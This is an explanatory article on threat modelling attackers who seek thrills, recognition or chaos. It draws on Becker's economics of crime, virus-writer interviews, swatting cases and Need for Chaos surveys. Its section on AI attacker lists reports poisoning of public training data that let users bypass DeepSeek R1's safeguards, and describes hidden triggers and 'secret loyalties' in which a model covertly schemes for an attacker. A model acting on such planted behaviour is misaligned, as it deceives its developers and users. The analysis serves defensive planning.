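# Threat modelling attackers who want chaos rather than profit or power

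## Threat models and the reasons people attack

Threat modelling means working out in advance who might attack something and how. The result, a threat model, is a written account of the possible attackers, what they can do, what they want and which defences matter. Banks, software companies and, more recently, AI developers write them. Most threat models assume that the attacker wants something easy to name, such as money, trade secrets, military advantage or a political result.

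Some attackers want neither profit nor power. People have released computer viruses to see how far they would spread, sent armed police to strangers' homes to amuse an audience, and killed out of hatred for society in general. A very small number have wanted everyone to die. Planners often leave such people out of threat models, partly because they can seem to have no motive. Whether the omission matters depends on how planners use motive in a threat model.

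### What goes into a threat model

Planners commonly describe an attacker in terms of capability, opportunity and intent. Capability covers skill, tools, money and time. Opportunity is an opening the attacker can reach, such as an unlocked door or a flaw in a program. Intent is what the attacker wants, and how badly. An attack needs all three. For example, a foreign intelligence service could probably tamper with a small town's waterworks if the control panel is connected to the internet, but it has little reason to. A resident who is furious about a bill has a reason but may not know how. The planner rules out anyone who lacks one of the three and spends the budget on defending against the rest.

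Bodeau, McCollum and Fox (2018) set out a formal framework for threat modelling in *Cyber Threat Modeling*, written for the US Department of Homeland Security. They defined threat modelling as "developing and applying a representation of adversarial threats", and built their framework from the adversary's intent, targeting and capabilities. Intent includes the attacker's goal, timeframe, persistence and concern for stealth. From these characteristics, a planner derives specific events and then whole scenarios. An organisation can run a war game on a scenario, compare security products against it, or tell its staff which traces of an intruder to look for.

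AI developers have adopted the method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a guide from an industry body whose members build the most advanced models, advises firms to write down their assumptions, including the skills and resources an attack requires and the vulnerabilities and intentions they are considering. A firm then describes the worst plausible outcomes and looks for the steps where an AI model's help would make the most difference. Security researchers use the term "uplift" for the amount a tool increases a person's ability to do harm.

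According to the Frontier Model Forum, firms mostly add safeguards either when a model could give significant uplift to people with little expertise or when it could carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. Laboratories can test for these capabilities, but nobody can test for intent in the same way. Planners instead make assumptions about intent early in threat modelling, so they don't write scenarios for attackers whose motives they haven't imagined.

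Motive also affects what an attack looks like. For this reason, *STIX v2.1* (2025), a format from the standards body OASIS that security teams use to share information about threats, includes a vocabulary of motives. It gives the example of a vandal seeking notoriety, whose attack may be intense and attention-grabbing but who "may quickly lose interest and move on". A spy in the same network would behave very differently, and the defender would need different controls.

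### The economic model of crime

In practice planners often guess at intent by asking what anyone would get out of an attack. Economists have a formal version of that question, which goes back to an essay that Gary Becker of the University of Chicago first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In simplified form, a person attacks if

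p·B − c − q·S > 0

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is the value of the result to the attacker, c is the effort and expense of the attack, q is the chance of being caught, and S is how severe the penalty seems to the attacker.

Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, a Nobel lecture, traced the idea to a parking space. Late for a student's oral examination at Columbia University, Becker weighed the price of a car park against the likelihood and size of a fine, and left the car illegally on the street. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car park cost $5, the fine was $20 and a warden came by one time in ten. Parking illegally saved $5 for certain and cost $2 on average, so it paid. (Becker did not get a ticket.)

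The original formula looks a little different. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

In this version, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment in money terms, Y is the income from the offence, and U is a function that converts income into utility, or how much a person values an outcome. For someone who cares only about averages, U is a straight line and the expression simplifies to Y − p·f. Replacing p with q and f with S, then writing Y as p·B − c, gives the simple version. The zero on its right-hand side stands for the best other use of the attacker's time. A bored teenager with a free summer gives up less by spending weeks on an attack than a programmer with a full-time job.

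Becker's model of crime is relevant to attackers who are not after money. He observed that the same prison sentence is a greater loss to some people than to others, because some could earn more outside. The severity of a punishment therefore depends on the person as well as the law, and for someone who expects nothing from the future it may be close to zero.

If offenders respond more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the sentence, as judges have long believed, Becker's model implies that they prefer risk. Given two gambles with the same average result, they take the one whose results vary more. This preference concerns only the shape of U, meaning how a person values larger and smaller incomes. Someone who enjoys danger for its own sake gets an additional reward, which the model has to include separately.

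### Rewards other than money

The model allows for such rewards. In a footnote to the original essay, Becker defined income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic". In his Nobel lecture, he argued that people pursue welfare as they conceive it, "whether they be selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic". Yet a few pages later even he narrowed reward to money, explaining that some individuals turn to crime because of "the financial rewards from crime compared to legal work".

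Research on offenders suggests that excitement and social status also motivate crime. *Deterring delinquents* (2006), a study in the *American Sociological Review*, found that theft and violence depended on the perceived risk of arrest, perceived opportunities and "psychic rewards", including excitement and social status. Thomas and Vogel (2019) examined why people's offending changes over time. Among the expectations they measured, changes in perceived social and intrinsic rewards were the main explanation, while changes in the expected risk of arrest had weak effects. Both studies concern ordinary crime, so they cannot establish what motivates a virus writer or a mass killer, but they do show that excitement and status matter even for theft, where money is the obvious motive.

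Threat modellers can usefully split an attacker's reward into material gain, recognition and inner satisfaction. Material gain means money, goods, secrets or power. Recognition is the attention or respect of other people. Inner satisfaction covers the excitement of making the attempt and the pleasure of seeing harm done. Recognition and inner satisfaction together make up the non-material reward. OASIS's vocabulary divides motives similarly, with separate entries for personal gain, notoriety, personal satisfaction and revenge. One attacker may have several motives at once, so someone who mainly wants a thrill may also take some money.

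The formula then needs more terms. The extension below is this reference's own illustration and not part of Becker's work:

p·(M + H) + v·R + T − c − q·S > 0

M is material gain and H is the satisfaction from harm actually done. Both depend on the attack succeeding, so both are multiplied by p. R is recognition, and v is the chance that the audience the attacker cares about notices. T is the satisfaction of trying, which the attacker gets regardless of the outcome.

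Some invented numbers illustrate what the split changes. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success (p = 0.05) and takes effort worth 2. The attacker has an even chance of being caught and feels the penalty as a loss of 12, so q·S is 6. A thief who values the loot at 10 expects 0.5 from the attack, for a total of 0.5 − 2 − 6 = −7.5, and doesn't attack. Another person has no interest in the loot but values recognition at 10, has an 80% chance of getting it, and enjoys the attempt at 3. Their total is 8 + 3 − 2 − 6 = 3, so they attack. Their total would still be 3 if the defender cut the chance of success to zero.

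The result depends on failed attacks earning recognition, which they often do. A botched attack can make the news, and friends in a chat room may admire the attacker's nerve. Let A be the extra recognition that comes from being caught, through the photograph, the trial and the headlines. Capture is then worth q·(A − S) to the attacker, and if A is larger than S, a higher chance of being caught makes the attack more attractive. How many real attackers fit that description is an empirical question. But some audiences respect only successful attacks, and for an attacker who wants to impress one of them, v falls as the defences improve.

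An attacker who wants only to see the harm done is more like the thief, because H appears alongside M in the formula and a successful defence removes both. With the same invented numbers, this attacker would have to value the harm at more than 160 before a 5% chance of success justified the effort and the risk. Someone who hates everything might value it that much, though ordinary spite may not be enough.

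A fair objection is that if any feeling can count as a reward, the formula can explain every attack after the event but cannot predict any. Becker replied that the economic approach is "a method of analysis, not an assumption about particular motivations". That works as a defence of the method, but whoever fills in the terms still has to support them with evidence. Writing "high T" beside an attacker's name explains nothing without some independent sign of it, such as what the person told friends beforehand, or whether they ever tried to sell what they took. The extended formula can still show which rewards a given defence affects. A lock acts on p and c, but it has no effect on T, and it affects v only if the audience cares about success.

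### Three meanings of "no gain"

Descriptions of these attackers often conflate three claims: that they get no money, that they get nothing at all, and that they accept ruin.

M is zero when an attacker gets no money or other material gain. This is common and easy to explain. In swatting, for example, someone makes a false emergency call so that armed police go to a stranger's address. The caller may earn nothing from it but still have an audience listening in.

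If an attacker got nothing from an attack, every reward in the formula would be zero. Only −c − q·S would remain, which can never be above zero, so under the model nobody would choose such an attack. Harm without any reward does occur, but mostly when the person did not intend it or did not choose freely. OASIS has entries for both cases. Accident covers the well-meaning employee who causes damage by mistake, and coercion covers the person who acts from fear of a loss. A third entry, "unpredictable", covers truly random and probably bizarre events. Such an event "seems to have no logical purpose to the victims", but the attacker may still have had one, since victims see the damage and seldom the chat room where somebody took credit for it.

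An attacker who accepts ruin expects death or a life sentence and goes ahead anyway, either because the reward is enormous or because the penalty matters little to someone who has already given up on living. Willingness to accept ruin doesn't depend on whether the attacker makes money. A suicide bomber whose group wants territory accepts ruin for a conventional political aim, while a teenager who defaces websites for fun gains nothing material and may be terrified of the police.

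When people describe an attack as having "no gain", they usually have evidence only that money wasn't involved, such as the lack of a ransom note, stolen goods or a list of demands. That isn't evidence that the attacker gained nothing at all or was willing to be ruined, though people often assume both. Either assumption would change a threat model considerably, because defenders couldn't predict an attacker who gets nothing from an attack or use threats to deter one who accepts ruin.

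### Two published lists of attackers

Whether a threat model includes attackers who want chaos often depends on the list of attacker types the planner starts with. Two recent lists from work on AI and security differ in whether they include such attackers.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines how progress in AI might favour attackers or defenders in computer networks. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) covers a narrower danger, secret tampering with AI models, either to make them work badly (sabotage) or to plant hidden behaviour that serves the attacker (subversion).

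| Attacker | Lohn | Banerjee and Aarne |
|---|---|---|
| States | Listed; aims vary | Listed; geopolitical competition, intelligence, sabotage |
| Insiders | Listed; disgruntled, recruited or careless | Listed; ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance |
| Terrorists | Listed; disruption or destruction | Listed; political agenda, military advantage |
| Criminals after money | Listed; usually financial gain | Considered and set aside |
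| Political activists | Listed; political or social ideology | Absent |
| Thrill seekers | Listed; curiosity or entertainment | Absent |
| Misaligned AI agents | Absent | Listed; goals their developers did not intend |

Lohn took the six categories from IBM and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022). The Canadian report lists one primary motive for each type of attacker, which is satisfaction for thrill-seekers. Thrill-seekers include most "script-kiddies" (people with little technical skill who run attack tools written by others), as well as hackers who probe systems without permission and may break something by accident.

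The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has changed its view of how much hacktivists, terrorist groups and thrill-seekers matter. *An Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2020) placed all three "at the lowest level of sophistication" and judged that their actions mostly had no lasting effect beyond the target's reputation. The 2022 edition still describes them as relying on widely available tools, but adds that they have at times caused physical and financial damage.

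Neither list has a separate category for attackers who want to destroy. The Canadian agency attributes "ideological violence" to terrorist groups. Lohn calls the category cyberterrorists and gives their motive as disruption or destruction, which stretches it to include people with no ideology. A planner using that list would have to classify a lone attacker who hates society as a terrorist, or as an insider if the attacker worked for the target.

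Banerjee and Aarne's table lists each attacker's motive, level of skill, limits on resources, means of access and consequences if caught. These are nearly the same terms that the economic model uses. They apply that model openly to criminals, whom they set aside because tampering with an AI model pays badly compared with ransomware or data theft and takes more skill than the return would justify. That argument is sound for people who want money, but they don't mention people who want a thrill or an audience. The closest attacker in the table is the insider with a personal grievance.

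Banerjee and Aarne's leading example fits their table poorly, because the person responsible was not a state, an insider, a terrorist or an AI. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories from which the developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, drew training data. This let users get around the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne describe the attack as the work of one person acting alone, and use it to argue that a state or a terrorist organisation could do far worse. They give no motive, and it would be wrong to assign one to a person whose work is finding such weaknesses.

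The omission is easier to defend for some kinds of tampering than for others. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about "secret loyalties", in which a model schemes for its attacker over a long period without anyone noticing. This takes great skill and works only while it stays hidden, so it would suit recognition seekers badly. For people who want notoriety, as OASIS puts it, "staying covert is not a priority". The omission is harder to defend for crude sabotage, or for a simple hidden trigger that the attacker can later reveal to win recognition. Banerjee and Aarne rate simple triggers as already feasible, and note that anyone can poison public data without access to the company that trains the model.

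Threat models usually give thrill seekers little attention because of their low skill, which is the part of their description most likely to change. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI tools to let large numbers of moderately skilled attackers pose threats that once required a state's resources, though they are writing about terrorists. OASIS records skill and motive in separate vocabularies, so its "hacker", who breaks into networks for the thrill or the challenge, may use advanced skills or a downloaded script. An expert hacker of this kind would be an exception in Lohn's category of thrill seekers and would not fit any row of Banerjee and Aarne's table.

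## Virus writers and swatters

It is hard to show that an attacker was seeking thrills, because most attackers leave little evidence of what they felt. Virus writers and swatters have left more. In the 1990s, dozens of people who wrote computer viruses (programs that copy themselves from one machine to another) talked to a researcher about their lives and motives. Swatters often perform for an online audience, and investigators have recovered some of the messages and videos they shared.

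### Sarah Gordon's interviews

Popular accounts in the early 1990s treated virus writers as a single, sinister type. In her 1994 study *The Generic Virus Writer*, Sarah Gordon listed some of the labels then in use, including "sociopath" and "genius gone mad", and tried to find out whether they fitted.

Gordon sent a survey directly to 47 virus writers and got 18 replies. Another 43 people from the virus-writing scene didn't want to fill in a survey but agreed to talk about their histories and motives. Three more sent hostile answers, which brought the total to 64. She followed up by email, telephone and online chat, and met some subjects in person. A few wouldn't reveal who they were, so she let them join a private chat channel anonymously.

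The survey asked respondents about their parents, friends and work, and about how they settled arguments. It also contained small reasoning puzzles, such as finding the number that is 30 less than three times itself (15). One respondent tried numbers until one worked, and another wrote an equation. Gordon cared more about the method than the answer, because psychologists had linked this kind of reasoning to moral development.

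To study moral development, she used a story from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. A woman is dying of cancer, and a pharmacist is charging $2,000 for a drug that might save her, ten times what it costs to make. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the money, so he breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg's scale sorts people by the reasons they give for saying whether he should have. At stages 1 and 2 they think about punishment and reward. At stage 3 they consider good intentions and the approval of others, and at stage 4 a duty to obey rules and keep order. At stage 5 they judge rules by the welfare of the many. At stage 6 they follow universal principles they have chosen, though Gordon noted that some versions of the scale omit this stage because no group seems to reason that way consistently.

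She then described four people in detail. All four had released viruses that later turned up "in the wild", meaning on the computers of people who hadn't asked for them.

| Subject | Stage | Gordon's verdict | Attitude to viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school student, 16 | 2 | Normal for his age | Thought destructive code unethical; felt "almost sorry" for people his viruses infected |
| College student, 18 | 4 | Normal, slightly above average | Admired authors whose main viruses did no damage |
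| Adult with a professional job | 4 | Below the norm | Called virus writing pointless, but still distributed viruses |
| Former virus writer, at college | 4 to 5, occasionally 6 | Slightly above the norm | Saw it as a hobby, and somewhat irresponsible |

The 16-year-old approved of the theft because "it was for a good cause". The college student approved too, but thought Heinz should be punished if he was caught. The former virus writer wanted Heinz convicted but given a lenient sentence, and asked how anyone would otherwise tell "good" stealing from "bad".

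These are thoughtful answers from people who had released viruses on strangers. The 16-year-old had written some twenty viruses, and three or four had reached the wild. Gordon argued that Kohlberg's scale measures how people reason about a dilemma, which is a poor guide to what they do. She cited earlier research showing that children's behaviour in one situation didn't predict their behaviour in another. A normal score is therefore weak evidence that someone won't cause harm.

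Some of the verdicts are also shaky. Calling a 16-year-old at stage 2 normal seems generous, since Gordon's own summary of Kohlberg lists stage 2 as typical of ten-year-olds and puts most criminals at stage 1 or 2. Placing the adult below the norm seems harsh. Gordon did so because none of the adult virus writers reasoned at stage 5, while the adults in a comparison group did, but she also wrote that adult men are typically at stage 4, as he was. She drew no conclusion from the difference and only recommended further study.

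Her main conclusion, that there is no typical virus writer, doesn't depend on those verdicts. Her subjects differed in age, income, education, friendships and motives. They also had no common enemy. The teenagers and college students hardly had one, while the adults consistently named society. Of three former virus writers, one also named society, one had never had an enemy, and the third said the enemy was within. The virus writers didn't seem to have any particular target except the makers of anti-virus software.

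A few well-documented exceptions are enough to refute the claim that all virus writers are malicious, but a sample like this can't establish how common such exceptions are. Most of the 47 people Gordon approached never returned the survey, and the most hostile were probably the least likely to write pages of answers for a researcher who disapproved of what they did. Those who answered had reason to present themselves as harmless. Both problems would make the group look gentler than it was.

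Gordon estimated that her respondents made up about half of the people whose viruses were in the wild. That figure assumes that the roughly 150 viruses then in the wild came from about 100 authors, and that everyone who answered was one of them. She acknowledged that she couldn't check who had written what, and that some respondents might have been trying to discredit the study.

### Why they said they did it

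Gordon went back to her subjects over the next few years. *Virus Writers* (Gordon, 1999), a three-part series for the trade magazine *Virus Bulletin*, reported that the college student had stopped and the former virus writer had not started again. Gordon expected the youngest to stop as well, and had lost touch with the adult. She called this "ageing out", meaning that as people grow up, they bring their behaviour into line with what they already believed was right. Three people are far too few to prove it, though researchers had seen the same pattern in other kinds of antisocial behaviour.

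The virus-writing scene was getting older, so growing up doesn't explain everything. Members of one well-known group averaged 23 years old, and the oldest was 33. Gordon had also talked with virus writers in their forties.

In the last part of the series, Gordon addressed the question people asked her most often, which was why virus writers do it. Some were simply curious. Others wanted to make a political protest, impress their friends, mark territory for their group or declare their love. (One virus contained a message to a woman named Ivana.) Being told not to write viruses encouraged some. A few anti-virus researchers had claimed that virus writers were too stupid to make a virus do a particular thing, and soon afterwards a virus would appear that did it or tried to.

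Most of these motives are either recognition or inner satisfaction. Political protest is neither, so a virus without a ransom demand could have had a conventional aim even before malware made money. Some virus writers believed that society depended too heavily on computers and that they had a duty to force people to reconsider.

Gordon separated these motives from the justifications that virus writers gave in public, which were mostly about research, education and freedom of information. One active virus writer told her that the educational excuse was a lie, and that he had used it himself. He had often wondered why he really wrote viruses, and his best answer was that it was a hobby, like tennis or stamp collecting, and that he felt bad when he had to go without it. This explanation is more believable than the research story because it does him no credit. His case is also a reason to be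 cautious about inferring motives from the outside, since he had thought about his own for years and still wasn't sure of them.

The former virus writer in the 1994 study was more definite, telling Gordon, "My productivity in writing viruses was directly proportional to my level of boredom." He stopped because he no longer had the time and had grown tired of viruses, which in the economic model means he had found a better use for his time.

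Several of Gordon's subjects disliked destructive viruses, and the scene's reaction to Melissa, which spread through hundreds of thousands of networked computers in 1999, suggests that other virus writers did too. Some who knew the man they suspected told Gordon that he loved to annoy people, hated destructive code and couldn't have realised how much trouble the virus would cause. Friends have reason to defend him, but their description fits what her earlier subjects said about themselves. Those subjects wanted their programs to spread and be noticed, and gave little thought to the people who had to clean up. A threat model that estimates damage from how much harm the attacker wants would have badly underestimated them.

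### From hobby to business

Sixteen years later, Martin (2015) wrote in *Throwback Thursday*, for *Virus Bulletin*, that the typical writer of malware (malicious software of any kind) was no longer "the lonely teenager wanting his 15 minutes of fame". Organised gangs running multimillion-dollar rackets had taken over, and states had begun to sponsor malware too.

The economic model offers a simple explanation. In 1994 few people banked or shopped online, so a virus on a home computer had little to steal. Once people moved their money and records onto networked machines, the material gain from an infection rose greatly.

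It is less clear whether individuals changed their motives. Hobbyists may have started to charge for what they used to do for fun, or people who would never have written a virus for fun may have started because it paid. Martin doesn't say which happened. Gordon's account of ageing out at least partly supports the second explanation. She described a population in which older members kept leaving, some for jobs in the computer industry, and adolescents took their places. In 1999 she used a similar argument to explain why more malicious viruses were circulating. Far more people had access to the internet, so more malicious people did too. "People are not getting worse," she wrote. If she was right, the usual motive for a crime can change within a decade even if very few individuals change their motives.

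The hobbyists' share of malware would have shrunk even if their number had stayed the same, because malware written for profit grew so much. Planners who concluded in 2015 that malware was now about money were right about most of it, but they had no evidence that people had stopped enjoying writing it.

### How swatting does harm

Swatting requires much less skill than writing a virus. The caller, who may be on the other side of the country, only has to tell a lie that gets armed police sent to an address. A dispatcher who hears that a man has shot his father and taken hostages has to send armed officers, because people might die if the report were true and nobody came. The officers arrive expecting a killer, and from then on the outcome depends on them and on whoever opens the door.

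In December 2017, swatting killed a man in Wichita, Kansas. Two young men, Casey Viner in Ohio and Shane Gaskill in Wichita, had fallen out over a bet while playing the video game *Call of Duty* online. CBS News's *Man gets 20 years for hoax call* put the bet at $1.50. Viner asked Tyler Barriss, a prolific hoaxer in Los Angeles, to swat Gaskill. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced In Deadly Wichita Swatting Case*, Gaskill noticed that Barriss was stalking him online, dared him to go ahead and gave him an address where he no longer lived.

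Andrew Finch, who was 28 and knew none of them, was at home there. He stepped outside to see why police had surrounded the house. Officers told him to put up his hands, and one shot him when he unexpectedly lowered them. He was unarmed. Insurance Journal's *Wichita, Kansas Settles Fatal SWAT Shooting Suit for $5M* (2023) reports that the officer, Justin Rapp, fired within ten seconds of Finch opening the door and later said he had thought Finch had a gun.

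A judge sentenced Barriss to 20 years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ohio Gamer Sentenced In Deadly Swatting Case* (2019) reports that Viner received 15 months and that prosecutors agreed to defer the case against Gaskill. Finch's family sued, and in 2022 a federal appeals court let them proceed against Rapp but not the city, according to The Lawrence Times' *Appeals court allows lawsuit against Wichita police officer to proceed* (2022). Wichita still agreed in 2023 to pay $5 million, which went to Finch's two children. Stafford's *City of Wichita settles fatal SWAT shooting for $5 million* reports that the police department did not discipline Rapp and later promoted him to detective.

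The people behind the call wanted different things. Viner wanted revenge for an argument about a game, and Gaskill seems to have wanted to show that he wasn't scared. Barriss had no quarrel with anyone in Wichita. Longreads' *The Prank That Killed Andrew Finch* (2018) quotes an interview in which he told *Wired* that swatting felt "like a kind of online power". He also pleaded guilty to dozens of other hoaxes, including false bomb threats against schools, shopping malls and television stations.

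Just after the shooting, someone using a Twitter account linked to the hoax contacted the security journalist Brian Krebs, and KrebsOnSecurity (2017) published the exchange. The person wrote that the thrill came from having to hide from the police. He said bomb threats were more fun than swatting, but he had begun to earn money from swatting requests. He also took credit for a bomb threat against the Federal Communications Commission, an offence to which Barriss later pleaded guilty. Asked whether he felt remorse about the death, he answered "of course I do".

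If that was sincere, nobody involved wanted Finch or anyone else to die. A swatter doesn't control how much harm the call does, and many hoaxes end with nothing worse than a frightened family. Even then, the officers and dispatchers who respond are unavailable for real emergencies.

Potential victims can do little to protect themselves. Axeel Melendez of Arizona warned the authorities that someone was trying to swat him, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is Swatting?* (2026). After a hoax, an encounter with police left him paralysed, and in July 2026 he was preparing a $176 million lawsuit.

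Some swatters act purely for gain. In 2020 a group harassed people to make them give up valuable Twitter and Instagram usernames. One target, Mark Herring, 60, died of a heart attack when police surrounded his home in response to a hoax call. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported that a court sentenced Shane Sonderman, who had helped to set up the call, to 60 months in prison. Such a call would sound much the same to a dispatcher as one made for fun.

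### Alan Filion's two motives

Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California, became a serial swatter "for both profit and recreation", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. His case is therefore a good test of whether thrill and profit can be told apart as motives. He made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, targeting religious institutions, schools, universities, government officials and private individuals. In February 2025, when he was 18, a federal court sentenced him to 48 months in prison.

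Filion advertised his services on social media with a scale of fees, which is evidence of a profit motive. The evidence that he also did it for recreation comes partly from his own account of how he started. In a January 2023 post, he wrote that he had first swatted someone two or three years earlier, and had decided to turn it into a business six to nine months before the post. If those dates are right, he had been swatting people for at least fifteen months before he began to charge. He also boasted that the police would usually drag his victims out of the house, handcuff them and search for dead bodies.

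Filion may have exaggerated, since a long record would have helped him attract customers. But if the sequence is roughly right, he was making calls before anyone paid him, so he didn't need money as a motive. It's unclear how many of the later calls he would have made without it. All of the 375 or so came after the date he gave for the start of the business, and the Justice Department's account doesn't separate paid calls from unpaid ones.

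The two motives would be easier to separate by examining each call individually, because investigators can look for a payment. The motive affects who is at risk. A paying customer chooses the victim, who is likely to be a rival or a former friend, whereas Filion could choose anyone when he called for his own amusement. Taking away the money would presumably protect the people customers target much better than those Filion chose himself.

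Filion also took part in a spree that looked political. He was an associate of Thomasz Szabo, a Romanian who ran online chat groups for trolls. In December 2023, Szabo told another member, Nemanja Radovanovic, that they should choose targets from both main American parties because "we are not on any side", according to an indictment quoted by Kunzelman (2026), in *Romanian man sentenced to prison for swatting spree*. A day later, prosecutors say, Radovanovic and Filion began calling. They targeted at least 25 members of Congress or their relatives, along with dozens of other officials. (The case against Radovanovic was still open in April 2026, when a judge gave Szabo four years.)

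Prosecutors wrote that Szabo started with ordinary trolling in 2018 and moved on to swatting by late 2020 because it had more "entertainment value" for him and his followers. Swatting and bomb threats often had real-world effects that the group could watch. Anyone classifying the spree by its victims would instead have put it under terrorism or political activism.

### Playing to an audience

Callum Dare's case shows that much of the reward can come from watching. Dare, from south Wales, helped run Doxbin, a site where people published others' home addresses and private details. He made no swatting calls himself, according to SC Media's *Man sentenced for role in swatting attacks* (2026), but he encouraged the people who did and edited footage of the police responses into montages to inspire more attacks.

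One of his compilations covered a hoax in Cardiff in December 2018, when Dare was 18. The caller claimed to have nail bombs and hostages in a city-centre hotel, and armed officers evacuated one of the city's busiest streets in the week before Christmas. Swansea Bay News reported that police later found CCTV, audio and news reports about the hoax on Dare's devices, edited together under the Doxbin logo. The caller had rung a journalist, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *South Wales man sentenced for encouraging "swatting"*. This suggests that the caller wanted news coverage as well as a police response.

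Dare pleaded guilty in June 2026 to encouraging or assisting the offences, seven years after the FBI first alerted Welsh police to him, and was sentenced to two years and three months. The prosecutor said that he had endangered people "for his own thrills". Police also recovered messages in which he claimed responsibility for several swattings in the United States and Canada. If he never made a call himself, he was taking credit either for helping to organise them or for other people's work, and either way he evidently valued the credit. A kit for stealing login details, found on his devices, hints at material gain as well, though investigators found no sign that he had used it.

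A threat model that lists only the people who carry out attacks would omit someone like Dare. He gave callers an audience, which increased their chance of recognition and kept a hoax entertaining long after the police had left. Sometimes the victim unwillingly provides the audience. IBTimes UK's *'Thank You for Not Trashing the Room!'* (2026) describes how armed police arrived to search the room of a British streamer, Tyrone, in October 2026 while he was broadcasting live to his viewers.

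The audience mattered even more in a wave of hoaxes against American universities in August 2025. On 21 August, callers falsely reported a gunman at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga and, a few hours later, at Villanova University near Philadelphia, where new students were gathering for an outdoor Mass. Students barricaded doors with furniture while police searched the campus. By 25 August, a group called Purgatory had very likely targeted at least ten universities, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports*.

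Purgatory belonged to the Com, a loose network of mostly English-speaking online groups, many of whose members are minors. The Com also includes 764, a network that preys on children. Purgatory's members made some of the calls in front of listeners, and OSV News' *Feds charge Purgatory cybercriminal in swatting attack on Villanova* cites an analyst who counted an audience of 41.

Researchers at the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, an American nonprofit, were also listening. They reported that a member using the name Gores told a security office at Bucknell University, in Pennsylvania, that a man with a rifle was walking around the library, while the others on the line laughed. The researchers immediately told Bucknell that it was a hoax. Gores then spent hours trying to provoke armed responses in Michigan, where the police realised that the calls were false. He also discussed news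 coverage of Villanova in the group's chat.

The listeners at Bucknell laughed before they could know whether the hoax had worked, so part of the reward came from the attempt. Success was still more rewarding, and after many failed calls, Purgatory boasted about the lockdowns it had caused at the University of Colorado Boulder and Kansas State University. GPAHE found that status in the Com rises with media attention and the harm done. "It is all for them to watch and glory in," Wendy Via, GPAHE's president, told reporters, according to the Miami Herald.

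Performing for an audience is risky for swatters because anyone may be watching. Analysts at the Center for Internet Security observed some of the calls as they happened and warned the police. In one case, an entertainment company was warned in time to avoid an evacuation.

Purgatory also sought money, publishing a price list after the first hoaxes had made the news. Filion seems to have started for fun and charged later too, but for Purgatory the publicity also served as advertising. Recognition can therefore bring material gain, and an outsider who first notices the group when the price list appears could easily mistake it for an ordinary criminal business.

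Federal prosecutors in Pennsylvania announced charges against a juvenile in April 2026. The defendant, a self-described member of Purgatory, picked the universities at random and had no connection with them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group "Purgatory"*. The prosecutors said that swatters often act to harass rivals or "to raise their profile" in online communities. The charges remain accusations, and because the law restricts disclosure in juvenile cases, the public may never see the evidence about the defendant's motives.

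Purgatory has been inactive since late 2025, but the Center for Internet Security has seen its members in similar groups. Other callers have also targeted universities. Michael Tedder, a 19-year-old from North Carolina, was sentenced to ten months in prison in June 2026 for threatening mass shootings in calls to three universities the previous September (U.S. Department of Justice, *Davie County Teen Sentenced to 10 Months in Prison*, 2026). In September 2026 somebody swatted the University of Utah while people were angry about a viral photograph of a student who appeared to be celebrating the death of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The caller may have been angry about the photograph, or may only have wanted to watch the police arrive. *Swatting Incident At U Of U* (Huntsman, 2026) reported no word on whether the swatting and the photograph were connected.

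## People who want society to collapse

Some attackers want society's institutions to fail, and a few have killed people to bring that closer. Swatters, by contrast, depend on a working society, because they need dispatchers, armed police and an audience to keep swatting.

People can want society to collapse for different reasons. A revolutionary may hope to build something new afterwards, while someone who feels overlooked may expect to do better once the people now on top have lost their position. Others may simply hate the way people live and want it to stop. Someone wants collapse for its own sake only if they would still want it even if nothing they valued came afterwards.

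In the extended formula, a person who wants collapse for itself is after H, the satisfaction from harm done. A person who expects to hold power afterwards is after M, because power counts as material gain, and their behaviour is easier to predict. They will probably spare the people and places they hope to rule, and they may give up if collapse stops looking useful. (Neither of them necessarily wants everyone dead, which is a rarer wish.)

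### Measuring the wish for disorder

Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) tried to measure this wish in the general public in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*. They ran eight surveys in the United States between February 2018 and February 2022, with 10,921 respondents in all. They defined the Need for Chaos as a wish for "a new beginning" brought about by destroying the existing order and its institutions.

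To build the scale, the researchers put 11 statements to 1,004 American adults and kept the seven that best measured a single attitude. Respondents rate their agreement with each on a seven-point scale. One statement describes thinking "just let them all burn" about political and social institutions. Another, unrelated to politics, is "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things." People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest.

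Most people scored low. The average was 0.17 after the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. That is about 2 on the original scale, where 1 is the strongest disagreement. The researchers called the people near the top a "nontrivial minority" but gave no percentage.

They then looked at whether the score predicted how people treat political rumours. In five of the surveys, respondents read several hostile stories about Democrats and several about Republicans, all circulating online at the time. One claimed that Barack Obama had set up a shadow government to bring down Donald Trump. Another claimed that a Republican tax bill had stopped Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, from covering cancer treatment. Respondents said how much they believed each story and whether they might share it on social media.

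For each standard deviation higher that people scored on Need for Chaos, they were about 10 points more willing to share the rumours on a 100-point scale, with a range of 4 to 19 points across the surveys. Their belief in the rumours was about 7 points higher. These figures control for education, gender, income, age and race.

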